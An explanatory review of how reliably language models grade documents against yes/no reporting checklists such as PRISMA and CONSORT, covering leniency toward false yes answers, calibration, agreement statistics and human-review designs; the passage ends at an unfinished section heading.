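# Language models as checklist graders of documents: reliability, calibration and false positive answers

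## What a checklist grader does and how its errors are measured

A checklist grader is a language model that reads a document and answers a fixed list of yes/no questions about it, called items. The yes answers add up to a score, say 31 out of 40, for how fully a medical paper reports its methods, how well a company's files meet a regulation, or how much an AI developer commits to in its safety policy. People have long done this work by hand, and the attraction of a model is speed. Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, had ten models check medical review articles against a reporting checklist. Checking an article took between half a minute and five minutes and cost at most 60 US cents.

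Checklist grading is part of a wider practice that researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a large language model (LLM) evaluates a text, most often one that another model wrote. Much of the evidence on graders' errors comes from other uses of this practice, where the model picks the better of two chatbot answers or marks a trivia answer right or wrong. This evidence applies only partly to checklists.

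### From the document to the score

The file is usually a PDF, so software first has to turn it into text. Kataoka and colleagues used an extraction service that recovers the document's structure and tables as well as its words. Company files can be too long to give to the model whole. *CTRAG* (2026), a system for compliance checks, cuts them into passages and retrieves those that seem relevant to each question. Both steps can introduce errors before the model answers anything. *AWARE-FX* (2026), which presents a method for scoring what companies disclose about currency hedging, notes that a score of zero may reflect a missing disclosure or a failure to retrieve a passage, recognise the characters or parse a table.

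Next the model receives an item and the rules for answering it. A German prompt in *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model the role of an expert auditor, one accounting requirement and the document. The model can answer yes, no, unclear (when context is missing) or not applicable. Answering "unclear" instead of yes or no is an abstention. A longer version of the prompt also asks for a step-by-step explanation that points to line numbers. Kataoka and colleagues did not allow abstention and required their models to answer yes or no with a brief rationale.

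The model then returns its answer, a supporting quotation and sometimes a figure for its confidence. Here is an invented item from a checklist for AI companies' safety policies:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | Does the policy give a named person or body the power to stop a model's release? |
| Rule | Answer yes only if the text names the person or body and states this power. Review or advice is not enough. |
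| Grader's answer | Yes |
| Supporting quotation | "The Safety Committee reviews all test results before release and advises the chief executive." |
| Confidence | 0.90 |
| Human reference | No |

The human reference is the answer that human coders agreed on. In this example, the quotation appears word for word in the policy, but the committee only advises, so the correct answer under the rule is no. A language model can easily make this mistake because, as *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) points out, it produces the answer and the citation together, and nothing in the mechanism makes the answer follow from the quotation. That study looked at 359 cases in which the correct answer to a yes/no question was no. Mistral Medium gave 40 wrong answers with verbatim quotations and 32 right ones. For Gemma 4, the counts were 26 and 5.

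The last step is to calculate a score from the answers, which requires choosing how to count each one. *W-RAG* (2026), a system that drafts company documents, has a model grade each draft by labeling every item on a practitioner's checklist as fully, partially or not satisfied, then converts the labels into numbers. Abstentions also need a scoring rule. A document with 24 yes answers, 8 no and 8 unclear scores 60% if "unclear" counts as a no and 75% if the unclear items are excluded.

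Some tasks do not add up the checklist answers. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications*, studied letters of credit, under which a bank must pay if the seller's documents comply with every term. A single wrong "no", which would lower a summed score by one point, is enough here to reject a compliant file.

### Reliability and validity

Grading is reliable if repeated runs, or different graders, give the same answers, and valid if those answers are right about what the checklist should measure. A grader that answered yes to every question would be perfectly reliable, but wrong whenever the correct answer was no.

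A model can give consistent answers and still be biased and inaccurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges that choose between two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from April 2025, had the highest test-retest reliability of the 16 models they ran repeatedly, at 0.992. It also favoured one position, first or second, about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would have split evenly. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs with an objectively correct choice, its Cohen's kappa was 0.289, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 0.875 on the same pairs. The closest equivalent to position bias in a yes/no checklist is a bias towards answering yes, and running the grader again would do little to expose either.

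Asking several different models is a better check than asking one model several times, but the gain is smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, and concluded that the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

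Models can agree closely with each other without being correct. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test of search results in Brazilian Portuguese, model annotators agreed with each other at kappas of 0.63 to 0.91, but mostly at 0.41 to 0.60 with the human annotators, who agreed among themselves at 0.55 to 0.73. The 0.91 comes from one model, gpt-5-mini (2025), under two different prompts, so it slightly overstates how well different models agree. A shared bias towards high relevance scores partly explains the models' weak agreement with humans, since models with less of this bias agreed better with people. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* that only experts who grade independently of the models can show whether the models' scores track expert judgement.

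### A document that meets 24 of 40 items

Measuring validity requires a human reference. Kataoka and colleagues used one in which two investigators assessed each article independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, with a third reviewer where necessary. Compared with the reference, each of the grader's answers is a correct yes, a correct no, a false yes (the reference has a no) or a false no (the reference has a yes). The section "Testing a grader against human coders" covers how many documents to sample and how to organise the coding.

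The grader's true positive rate is the share of met items that it marks yes, and its true negative rate is the share of unmet items that it marks no. In medical statistics, these are called sensitivity and specificity. The base rate describes the document and is the share of items that are met according to the human reference.

Suppose a document meets 24 of 40 items, a base rate of 60%, and the grader has a true positive rate of 0.96 and a true negative rate of 0.25. These rates are based on *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which tested fourteen models on judging feedback on school pupils' programs. Most of the models had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%. On an actual checklist, Kataoka and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 97.3% and a true negative rate of 33.9% for GPT-4o (2024). On the same ten articles, the rates for GPT-5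 (2025) were 77.2% and 85.7%, so the example represents only one kind of grader.

On average over many such documents, the grader marks 23.04 (0.96 × 24) of the 24 met items as yes, correctly marks 4 (0.25 × 16) of the 16 unmet items as no, and wrongly marks the other 12 as yes.

| | Item met | Item not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader marks yes | 23.04 | 12 (false yes) | 35.04 |
| Grader marks no | 0.96 (false no) | 4 | 4.96 |
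| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The score is the total of the top row, 35.04 out of 40, or 87.6%, for a document that deserves 60%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is (23.04 + 4) / 40 = 67.6%. Marking every item yes without reading the document would give 60% accuracy.

Cohen's kappa puts that comparison on a scale. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own proportion of yes answers, then divides the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The human reference has 60% yes answers and the grader 87.6%, so by chance both would answer yes in 0.60 × 0.876 = 52.6% of cases and no in 0.40 × 0.124 = 5.0%. Chance agreement is therefore 57.5%, calculated from unrounded figures. With observed agreement of 67.6%, kappa is (0.676 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.24.

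A grader is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Suppose this grader gave all 35 of its yes answers a confidence of 0.9. If it were well calibrated, 31 or 32 of them would be right, but only 23 are. The section "Whether a grader's confidence matches its accuracy" covers ways to measure the mismatch.

The same grader looks better or worse depending on the document in front of it:

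| Items met | Expected score | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 (30%) | 81.3% | 46.3% | 0.14 |
| 24 of 40 (60%) | 87.6% | 67.6% | 0.24 |
| 36 of 40 (90%) | 93.9% | 88.9% | 0.25 |

The grader is the same in every row. Someone who tested it only on thorough documents would report an accuracy of 89% and might reasonably think it fit for use. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to both accuracy and kappa because they change with the base rate. They prefer the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is 60.5% in all three rows. They add that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the grader is compared with the truth rather than with another rater's opinion. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, replaced Cohen's kappa with the related Scott's pi, which computes chance agreement from the two raters'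 pooled proportions and so penalises a grader whose share of yes answers differs from the humans'. Scott's pi is 0.16 for the document with 24 met items. None of these single numbers can replace the two rates, because a balanced average treats a false yes and a false no as equally bad, while an auditor may consider one worse than the other.

The expected score follows a simple formula, which both Jain and colleagues and Collot and colleagues give in their own notation:

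score = true positive rate × base rate + (1 − true negative rate) × (1 − base rate)

One can solve the formula for the true rate, given the observed one, as the section "Programming feedback checked by fourteen models" explains. The formula also shows that the grader's errors shrink the differences between documents. The first two documents in the table differ by 30 percentage points in truth but by 6.3 in score. The shrinkage factor, here 0.21, is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus one, which statisticians call Youden's J. The better document still scores higher on average, provided the grader's two rates are the same for both, but noise can hide a gap of six points much more easily than a gap of thirty.

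### Why a false yes matters in an audit

Auditors distinguished between these two kinds of error long before language models existed. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, separates the risk of incorrect rejection from the risk of incorrect acceptance. An auditor who wrongly concludes that an account is misstated will ordinarily do more work and find the mistake, which makes the audit less efficient. Wrongly accepting a misstated account makes the audit less effective. The standard concerns errors caused by misleading samples rather than by misreading, but the same asymmetry applies to checklist graders. A false yes credits a company with a disclosure or safeguard that is not there and prompts nobody to look again, whereas a false no gives the company a reason to complain.

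Choi and colleagues describe the same imbalance in banking, where a false rejection wastes an examiner's time and a false acceptance can make the bank pay against faulty documents. Of their 345 real cases, 281 were compliant, so a rule that passed everything was 81.5% accurate, higher than any system they tested. When they gave Qwen3.5-9B only the requirements and the facts and asked for a verdict, it accepted 58 of the 64 faulty cases. *FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking financial claims, calls this danger "false assurance" and sends its flags to a human reviewer.

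Models do not always err in this direction, so bias needs to be measured for each grader and each set-up. Thakur and colleagues estimated how often a judge marks a trivia answer "correct" when its verdict does not depend on whether the answer is right; a value of 0.5 would mean that it favours neither verdict. They found 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, both from before 2026, but 0.19 for JudgeLM 7B, a model trained specifically for judging. In the letter-of-credit study, the same Qwen3.5-9B erred heavily in the opposite direction when it worked as an agent that looked up facts one at a time, rejecting 243 of the 281 compliant cases.

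When a grader leans towards yes, the usual form of human review misses it because the reviewer rereads only the items marked no. In the 40-item example, the reviewer would check about five items and find the one false no, but all twelve false yes answers are among the other 35.

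## Medical papers scored against reporting checklists

Medical journals have worked with checklists since the 1990s. Groups of methodologists publish reporting guidelines, which list what the authors of a given kind of study should tell their readers, and many journals require authors to follow them. Other researchers then count how many of the items published papers meet. Anyone who wants to test a language model on this task can therefore compare its answers with ratings that people have already made. Researchers have run such tests with five guidelines:

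| Guideline | Kind of paper | Size | One thing authors must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA 2020 | Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question | 27 items, 42 with subitems | The full search strategy for every database |
| PRIOR | Overviews, which summarise several systematic reviews | 27 items, 46 with subitems | How far the reviews overlap in the studies they cover |
| CONSORT 2010 | Randomised trials | 25 items, 37 with subitems | How staff kept the next patient's treatment group secret until enrolment |
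| STROBE | Observational studies | 22 items | How the authors dealt with participants who dropped out |
| CHEERS | Economic evaluations of treatments | 26 items in the test below | Why the authors compared these treatments |

All five concern reporting, not quality. A trial report meets the item on randomisation if it describes the method, even a poor one, and the report of a well-run trial fails any item it leaves out. The grader only has to find statements in a text, but unmet items are difficult for a language model because the paper often contains something similar to the missing statement.

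### Four chatbots on forty acupuncture papers

Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines*, tested four free chatbots that require no programming: ChatGPT (GPT-4o), DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Max. They took 20 systematic reviews at random from a study that had rated acupuncture reviews against PRISMA, and 20 overviews from a study that had rated acupuncture overviews against PRIOR. In March 2025 they uploaded each PDF with a prompt they had refined on three papers per guideline. The chatbot rated every subitem as reported (1 point), partially reported (0.5) or not reported (0), and the average was the paper's adherence score.

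| Rater | PRISMA: mean score | PRISMA: accuracy | PRIOR: mean score | PRIOR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 61.2% | reference | 57.1% | reference |
| ChatGPT | 90.0% | 61.8% | 63.2% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek | 90.6% | 67.3% | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini | 84.3% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen | 89.2% | 60.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% |

On PRISMA, every chatbot scored the reviews 23 to 30 points higher than the experts did. The excess was largest for the weakest reviews, so the chatbots' scores bunched together near the top. Subtracting a constant 25 or 30 points would not correct the scores, because the chatbots also ranked the reviews differently from the experts. Their scores correlated with the experts' at 0.36 to 0.60, and only ChatGPT's correlation was statistically significant. For a single review, ChatGPT's excess could plausibly be anything from 12 to 47 points.

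On PRIOR, the gap shrank to between 6 and 14 points. ChatGPT's average did not differ significantly from the experts', and Forero and colleagues conclude that it performed similarly to them. That is hard to accept because ChatGPT had the lowest accuracy of the four chatbots, with about a third of the subitems wrong, even though it had the smallest gap. Its false yes and false no answers largely cancelled out, so its total was nearly right. DeepSeek had the highest accuracy despite having the largest gap. With only 20 overviews, a real gap of six points could also easily fail to reach significance.

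### Partial credit and borrowed ratings

Part of the PRISMA gap could come from the half points given for partial reporting. If a review reports 20 of the 42 subitems fully, 10 partly and 12 not at all, it scores 25 out of 42, or 59.5%, with half points. A strict grader that counts partial reporting as a no would give it 47.6%, and a lenient one that counts it as a yes would give it 71.4%. The lenient score is about 12 percentage points above the half-point score, even though it includes no credit for missing subitems.

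Leniency of this kind cannot explain all of ChatGPT's excess. The excess of 28.8 percentage points equals 12.1 of the 42 available points. If accuracy is the share of exact matches, an accuracy of 61.8% means about 16 wrong subitems per review, and 16 half-point errors would add only 8 points. Reaching 12 requires at least eight full-point errors, in which ChatGPT marked a subitem as fully reported and the experts marked it as missing.

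The difference between the two guidelines is harder to explain. The experts gave both sets of papers similar scores, while the chatbots' average fell from 88.5% on PRISMA to 67.0% on PRIOR. The human ratings may differ in strictness, since they came from two earlier publications by different teams and Forero and colleagues did not rate the papers again. A strict team for PRISMA and a lenient one for PRIOR would produce this pattern even if the chatbots were equally good at both. Forero and colleagues also took their half-point rule from the PRIOR study, so the experts may have used a different scale from the chatbots on PRISMA.

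Familiarity with the checklist is another possible explanation. PRISMA 2020 has more than 86,000 citations, and systematic reviews routinely state that they followed it and use matching headings. A chatbot may take the statement and the headings as evidence that the required content is there. PRIOR appeared only in 2022, and authors who have never seen it are less likely to include either. This is a guess, which one could test by deleting the word "PRISMA" from the reviews and grading them again.

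Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, had six models from 2023 and 2024 rate 41 trials of medical AI systems on the 11 items of CONSORT-AI, an extension of CONSORT. The models agreed with ratings from an earlier published review on 61.9% to 86.5% of the items, and a January 2024 version of GPT-4 agreed most often. Luo and colleagues then rated the trials themselves, and the same GPT-4 answers agreed with 81.6% of their ratings. The two sets of human ratings had a kappa of 0.65, and Luo and colleagues found that the earlier review had got some items wrong. Changing the human reference therefore moved GPT-4's agreement by about five points, which is almost as much as ChatGPT's gap on PRIOR but far less than the gaps on PRISMA.

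Other teams' ratings also suggest that the bias on PRISMA is real. Kataoka and colleagues measured a true negative rate of 33.9% for GPT-4o against one team's ratings of emergency-medicine reviews. The rate was 32.2% against another team's ratings of rehabilitation reviews. At GPT-4o's rates on the emergency-medicine reviews, a document that deserves 61.2% would score about 85%, close to the 90.0% that ChatGPT gave the acupuncture reviews.

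### Items that a grader always marks yes

An overall true negative rate says nothing about where the errors fall. Kataoka and colleagues looked into this with Qwen3-Max (2025), which they ran on 120 rehabilitation reviews and 53 PRISMA items, 41 for the main text and 12 for the abstract. Its true positive rate was 95.1% and its true negative rate 49.3%. Their item-level counts add up to about 1,170 false yes answers and 180 false no, and both kinds cluster heavily:

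| PRISMA item | False yes, out of unmet | False no, out of met |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for tabulating or displaying results | 92 of 92 | 0 of 28 |
| Variables collected other than outcomes | 75 of 75 | 0 of 45 |
| Outcomes for which the authors sought data | 68 of 68 | 0 of 52 |
| Included studies (in the abstract) | 93 of 98 | 0 of 22 |
| Method for assessing the certainty of the evidence | 3 of 76 | 1 of 44 |
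| Full search strategy | 19 of 58 | 33 of 62 |
| Availability of data and code | 4 of 29 | 55 of 91 |
| Amendments to the protocol | 4 of 62 | 50 of 58 |

The model answered yes for all 120 reviews on the first three of these items and on ten others. Its answers on these thirteen items, a quarter of the checklist, therefore do not distinguish one review from another.

Most of the items with many false yes answers concern how the authors handled their data. Every systematic review contains tables and outcomes, so a grader will always find something on the subject. But these items require a description of the method, and many authors show a table without saying how they decided what to put in it. Qwen3-Max did much better on items that name a distinct procedure that a review either includes or lacks, such as an assessment of how certain the evidence is.

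The false no answers are even more concentrated. Three items, on protocol amendments, data availability and the search strategy, account for about three quarters of them. The errors on amendments may have occurred because the human raters gave credit to reviews that had nothing to amend, whereas the model answered no when a review had no statement about amendments.

The models had the guideline's full text in the prompt, so a missing guideline does not explain the false yes answers. When Kataoka and colleagues left the checklist out, the average accuracy of ten models fell from about 79% to 45.2%. Whether the checklist was in plain text or a structured format made no difference. Newer models did not stand out. On ten rehabilitation reviews, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both from November 2025, reached 81.3% and 80.2%, while the cheaper and slightly older Grok 4 Fast reached 83.0%. Several quite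 different models reached around 80%, so inconsistencies in the human reference may account for part of the remaining error.

### Events that did not happen

CONSORT includes some items about events that occur in only some trials: changes to the methods after the trial began (item 3b), changes to the outcomes (6b), interim analyses and stopping rules (7b), and why the trial ended or was stopped (14b). When a paper mentions none of these, as many do, it is not obvious how a grader should answer. Two research teams took opposite views on this when they built their human reference answers.

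He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on 150 trials. Two methodologists rated each trial as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable on the 37 CONSORT subitems, and a third settled their disagreements. The models' most frequent systematic error was to choose "not applicable" because the article didn't mention something, such as changes to the methods. He, Bian and colleagues consider "non-compliant" the right answer in these cases because they count silence as a reporting failure.

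Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used GPT-4o-mini (2024) to grade 21,041 trial reports. Four checklist items concerned events that don't happen in every trial. When a paper mentioned no such event, the model tended to answer "not met", and the human checkers counted that as wrong because there had been nothing to report. The team dropped these four items from its analysis and acknowledges that this probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is.

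A grader that satisfied He and colleagues on items 3b, 7b and 14b would therefore fail the check by Srinivasan and colleagues, however good the model is. The checklist's writers must decide how to score a paper that doesn't mention the event before anyone can measure false yes and false no answers on such items. Srinivasan and colleagues propose asking first whether the event occurred and then whether the authors reported it. This helps only if the paper gives some sign of the event, since a grader cannot detect an interim analysis that the authors never mention.

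A paper's score can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the model's answers. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) gave three models the same prompt and 20 immunology trials from 2015 and 2016. The models awarded 1, 0.5 or 0 points on each of the 37 subitems, and a subitem that did not apply scored 0. If four subitems do not apply because the events they cover never occurred, a trial can score at most 33 out of 37 points, or 89.2%, which is below the study's 90% benchmark for good reporting.

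The models' average scores for the same trials were 80.8% from GPT-4o (2024), 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). GPT-4o scored five of the 20 trials above the 90% benchmark, and the other two models scored none above it. The models agreed almost completely on whether a paper gave its background and objectives. They differed most on item 14b, where the highest and lowest model averages were 0.70 points apart, followed by the similarity of the treatments in blinded trials (0.55) and the reporting of dropouts and exclusions (0.53). Tsybulnik and colleagues suspect that the models find the same passages but differ in how strictly they treat an item that a paper only partly meets, which would make the half point the main source of disagreement. They had no human ratings of these trials, so it is unknown which model was most accurate. An editor who switched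 models could change a paper's score by 26 points.

### Silence counted as a yes, and neighbouring subjects

He and colleagues found the same weakness on CONSORT that Kataoka and colleagues found on PRISMA. In the CONSORT human reference, 3,868 of 5,550 answers were compliant, 847 were non-compliant and 835 were not applicable. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), one of the two best models, got 80.6% of the answers right, but marking every answer compliant would have got 69.7% right. Gemini's kappa was only 0.28. He and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well the models found non-compliant items. It is high only if a model finds most of them and raises few false alarms. GPT-5 mini (2025) had the highest score, 0.385, and GPT-4o scored 0.166. On compliant items, the top models scored almost 0.89.

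The output format probably contributed to this. The prompt told the models to list only the non-compliant and not applicable items, each with a reason, so any item a model missed, or left out by ending its list early, counted as compliant. The format is easy to change, but it cannot be the only cause, because Kataoka and colleagues required a yes or no with a rationale for each item and still found many false yes answers.

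Another cause is confusion between related topics. He and colleagues report that models frequently cited a passage on how the trial generated its random sequence as evidence for allocation concealment. These are separate safeguards. A computer can produce a random list of treatments, but if the list hangs on the clinic wall, a doctor can see which treatment comes next and choose the patient accordingly. Papers usually describe the two safeguards close together, using much of the same vocabulary.

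Luo and colleagues found a similar confusion in the CONSORT-AI item with the poorest results, which had an average agreement of 48.8% across the six models. The item requires the inclusion and exclusion criteria for the input data, such as a minimum image resolution. In one trial, GPT-4 instead extracted the patients' age range, which was a real passage about inclusion criteria, but for people rather than images. The section "Checking the quotations given as evidence" discusses when a genuine quotation supports the answer.

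Luo and colleagues also describe an error in the opposite direction. One item requires the version of the AI algorithm, and many trials gave its development date instead. The human raters accepted a date as a less precise way of reporting the version, but the models did not.

### Graders that lean towards no

Even older models can give few false yes answers. Before grading their 21,041 papers, Srinivasan and colleagues tested four models on 50 trials in which annotators had marked the sentences that address each CONSORT item. The model read the whole article separately for each item and wrote out its reasoning before deciding. Of GPT-4o-mini's yes answers, 97% were right, but it found only 77% of the items that were met, which works out to about ten false no answers for every false yes.

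The results for GPT-4o are the most surprising, because the same model is so lenient on PRISMA. In the test by Srinivasan and colleagues, its true positive rate was 75%, and its other published figures imply a true negative rate of roughly 85%. This test and the one by Kataoka and colleagues differ in the guideline, the human reference and the prompt, so it is unclear which difference made the model less lenient. Asking about one item at a time is a plausible reason, since a model that answers 53 items at once has less opportunity to examine each of them.

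Srinivasan and colleagues also had four reviewers check GPT-4o-mini's answers for 70 of the papers in the large collection. They judged 81.2% of the answers correct, 10.4% partially correct and 8.4% incorrect. The article's discussion gives the agreement with human experts as 91.7%, which counts the partially correct answers as fully correct. Besides false yes answers about events that never happened, the reviewers found one other typical false yes, in which the model inferred a trial's location from the authors' university addresses.

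GPT-4o also leaned towards answering no in a test on CHEERS, which used 110 health-economics papers and 26 items, each in a separate prompt. Its average score was 16.1 out of 26, while the human ratings implied either 17.3 or 20.3, depending on how disagreements between the two reviewers are resolved. Its true positive rate was 75% and its true negative rate 86% by the ratings less favourable to the model, and 92% and 99% by the more favourable ones. The reviewers saw each of the model's answers, with an explanation and a quotation, and judged whether it was accurate. Because they did not grade the papers independently, they may have been drawn towards agreeing with the model.

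The errors on CHEERS again depended on the item. By the less favourable ratings, GPT-4o found only 10 to 12% of the met items on two subjects that authors tend to treat indirectly: how a treatment's effects differ between groups of people, and what difference involving patients in the study made. On the item about background and objectives, it answered yes for nearly every paper. Some items combine several requirements, such as a study's setting, location and dates. Authors often report one and omit another, and the reviewers disagreed on whether that should count as a yes.

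Two more recent models were stricter than some human raters in a test on STROBE. Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors*, compared ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with three junior reviewers, one mid-level reviewer and one senior reviewer on 17 rheumatology papers, and with checklists filled in by the papers' own authors. All the raters together agreed on 85.0% of the answers. On whether a paper described its sensitivity analyses, which test how far the results depend on the study's assumptions, the authors and the junior reviewers tended to say yes. The models were closer to the senior reviewer and had only slight to fair agreement with the authors.

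The prompt may well have produced this strictness. It told the models to answer no whenever the information was "incomplete, implicit, vague, or only partially reported", and it included two papers with a human rater's scores to show where the threshold was. Such an instruction can reduce agreement with human reviewers. On the handling of participants who dropped out, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the senior reviewer less often than chance would predict. Bilgin and colleagues suggest that the model looked for an explicit sentence, while an experienced reader can work out the answer from a table or flowchart.

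The high overall agreement deserves some caution as well. Bilgin and colleagues looked at 189 articles from journals that require STROBE but could use only the 17 that came with a complete, accessible checklist. Such papers are probably better reported than most, which leaves few unmet items on which a grader could give a false yes. The team reports only agreement coefficients, which are not enough to calculate how often the models gave a false yes.

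### Passing disagreements to a second person

Systematic reviewers traditionally handle unreliable ratings by having two people rate every paper and discuss their differences. In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (2024), Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues asked whether a model could take over part of the second person's work. They had five models that are now very old (Claude 3 Opus, Claude 2, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x22B) rate 112 systematic reviews in children's surgery against an earlier, 27-item version of PRISMA. Two surgeons had already rated these reviews and agreed on a final answer for each item, and those answers served as the human reference.

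On their own, the models got between 63% (GPT-3.5) and 70% (Claude 3 Opus) of the answers right, against 89% for one surgeon. The comparison favours the surgeon, who had helped decide the reference answers. Woelfle and colleagues then tried two ways of accepting some answers and passing the rest to a person. The first accepted an answer if enough of nine runs of the five models agreed. The second accepted an answer if one surgeon and one model agreed.

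| Who rates | Answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| One surgeon | 100% | 89% |
| Nine model runs, at least five agree | 96% | 75% |
| Nine model runs, at least seven agree | 65% | 83% |
| Nine model runs, all agree | 26% | 88% |
| The surgeon and GPT-4 agree | 75% | 89% |
| The surgeon and Claude 2 agree | 65% | 96% |

Agreement among the models was a poor substitute for a human rater. When all nine runs gave the same answer, they were right no more often than the surgeon alone, and the other three quarters of the answers still needed a human rater. The surgeon and Claude 2 agreed on 65% of the answers, and 96% of those were correct. If the second surgeon rated only the remaining 35%, and discussion always led to the reference answer, the whole procedure would be 97% accurate.

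The choice of model mattered even though GPT-4 and Claude 2 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 69% and 70%. GPT-4 added nothing to the accuracy of the accepted answers because it shared most of the surgeon's errors. Of the 338 cases in which the surgeon's answer differed from the reference, GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer in 239 and Claude 2 in only 87. A second rater is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first, so anyone planning such a procedure should measure the errors that the person and the model share.

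The benefit also depended on the task. On AMSTAR, an 11-item checklist for the methods of systematic reviews, the surgeon and Claude 3 Opus agreed on 70% of the answers, and 95% of those shared answers were right. On PRECIS-2, a scale for how closely a trial resembles ordinary medical care, human raters agreed only 57% of the time, and 70% to 76% of the answers still needed a second person. Woelfle and colleagues warn that the time saved may be less than these percentages suggest, because the second person may have to read most of the paper even to rate a third of the items.

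In this procedure a person still rates every item once. A less laborious one, suggested by He and colleagues, has the model first clear the items that are obviously well reported, so that people check only the rest. That would suit a grader whose yes answers are nearly always right, as GPT-4o-mini's were in the test by Srinivasan and colleagues. On PRISMA, however, Qwen3-Max would clear half of all the unmet items.

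## Programming feedback checked by fourteen models

The error rates for the lenient grader in the 40-item example come from a different task, in which models check feedback on pupils' programs. Jain and colleagues asked fourteen models to correct each of 366 faulty Python programs, written by high-school pupils for 69 assignments, and to explain the mistakes line by line. Each model then checked the feedback from all fourteen, including its own. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and include five from OpenAI (from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1), four Gemini models, three Claude models, Qwen Coder Plus and DeepSeek V2.5.

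The checker received the assignment, the pupil's program, the test results, the corrected program and the feedback. It had to list the pupil's mistakes, compare the two programs, and mark each comment valid or invalid with a short analysis. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the fourteen models, and labelling five of those six sets took about 200 hours. They counted a comment as invalid if it was wrong or referred to code the pupil had not written. A false yes in this study is an invalid comment that a checker marks valid.

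The models typically had a true positive rate above 96% but a true negative rate below 25%, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate, 53.5%, but also the lowest true positive rate, 83.8%.

### How rare errors hide the bias

Only 453 of the 5,973 labelled comments were invalid, or 7.6%. Someone who marked every comment valid without reading it would therefore be right 92.4% of the time. Here is how two checkers compare with that on 1,000 such comments, 76 of them invalid:

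| Checker | Invalid comments caught | Valid comments rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything valid | 0 | 0 | 92.4% |
| Typical model (rates of 96% and 25%) | 19 | 37 | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.8% and 53.5%) | 41 | 150 | 81.5% |

Ranking the three by accuracy puts them in exactly the wrong order for finding bad feedback. The typical model's accuracy looks respectable, but the model misses three out of four invalid comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro finds twice as many invalid comments as the typical model, but nearly four out of five comments it rejects are fine, so a person would have to check its rejections.

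The estimated share of valid feedback also looks about right. The typical model would mark 94.4% of the comments valid, only two points above the true share, because there are few invalid comments for it to wrongly accept. In the 40-item example, the same leniency added almost 28 points to the estimate.

Individual checkers could still be far off. Their estimates for Qwen Coder Plus ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, compared with 92.8% based on the human labels. The largest error by any single checker was this 17.6-point underestimate, even though the checkers were generally biased towards "valid".

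### Majority vote, veto and missing answers

Jain and colleagues first tried a majority vote, counting a comment as valid if at least eight of the fourteen checkers marked it valid. This reduced the largest error for any of the six labelled models only from 17.6 to 14.8 points.

Much of the remaining error came from missing answers rather than poor judgement. About 18,000 of the 193,000 answers, or 9.7%, were missing because the checker had returned them in an unusable form. For example, a checker might reword the comment so that software could not match it to the original, give the wrong line number, or invent a label such as "partially valid". Under a rule that requires eight votes for "valid", a missing answer has the same effect as a vote for "invalid". Jain and colleagues repaired many of these answers by standardising the labels and matching comments with nearly the same wording, which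 reduced the missing share to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points. Users of checklist graders should count unusable answers separately before turning them into a yes or a no.

A veto rule worked better, reducing the largest error to 2.8 points. Under this rule, a comment is invalid if at least four of the fourteen checkers reject it, so a missing answer does not count as a rejection. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, and they report a higher figure of 4.4 points in their appendix for feedback sets not used in the calibration.

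The veto estimates the share of valid feedback well but judges individual comments poorly. Its true positive rate was 95.5% and its true negative rate 30.9%. Out of 1,000 comments, it would reject 42 valid ones and accept 53 of the 76 invalid ones. These errors largely cancel out when estimating the overall share, but a teacher who used the veto to filter feedback would still pass on more than two thirds of the invalid comments.

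### Why extra votes add little

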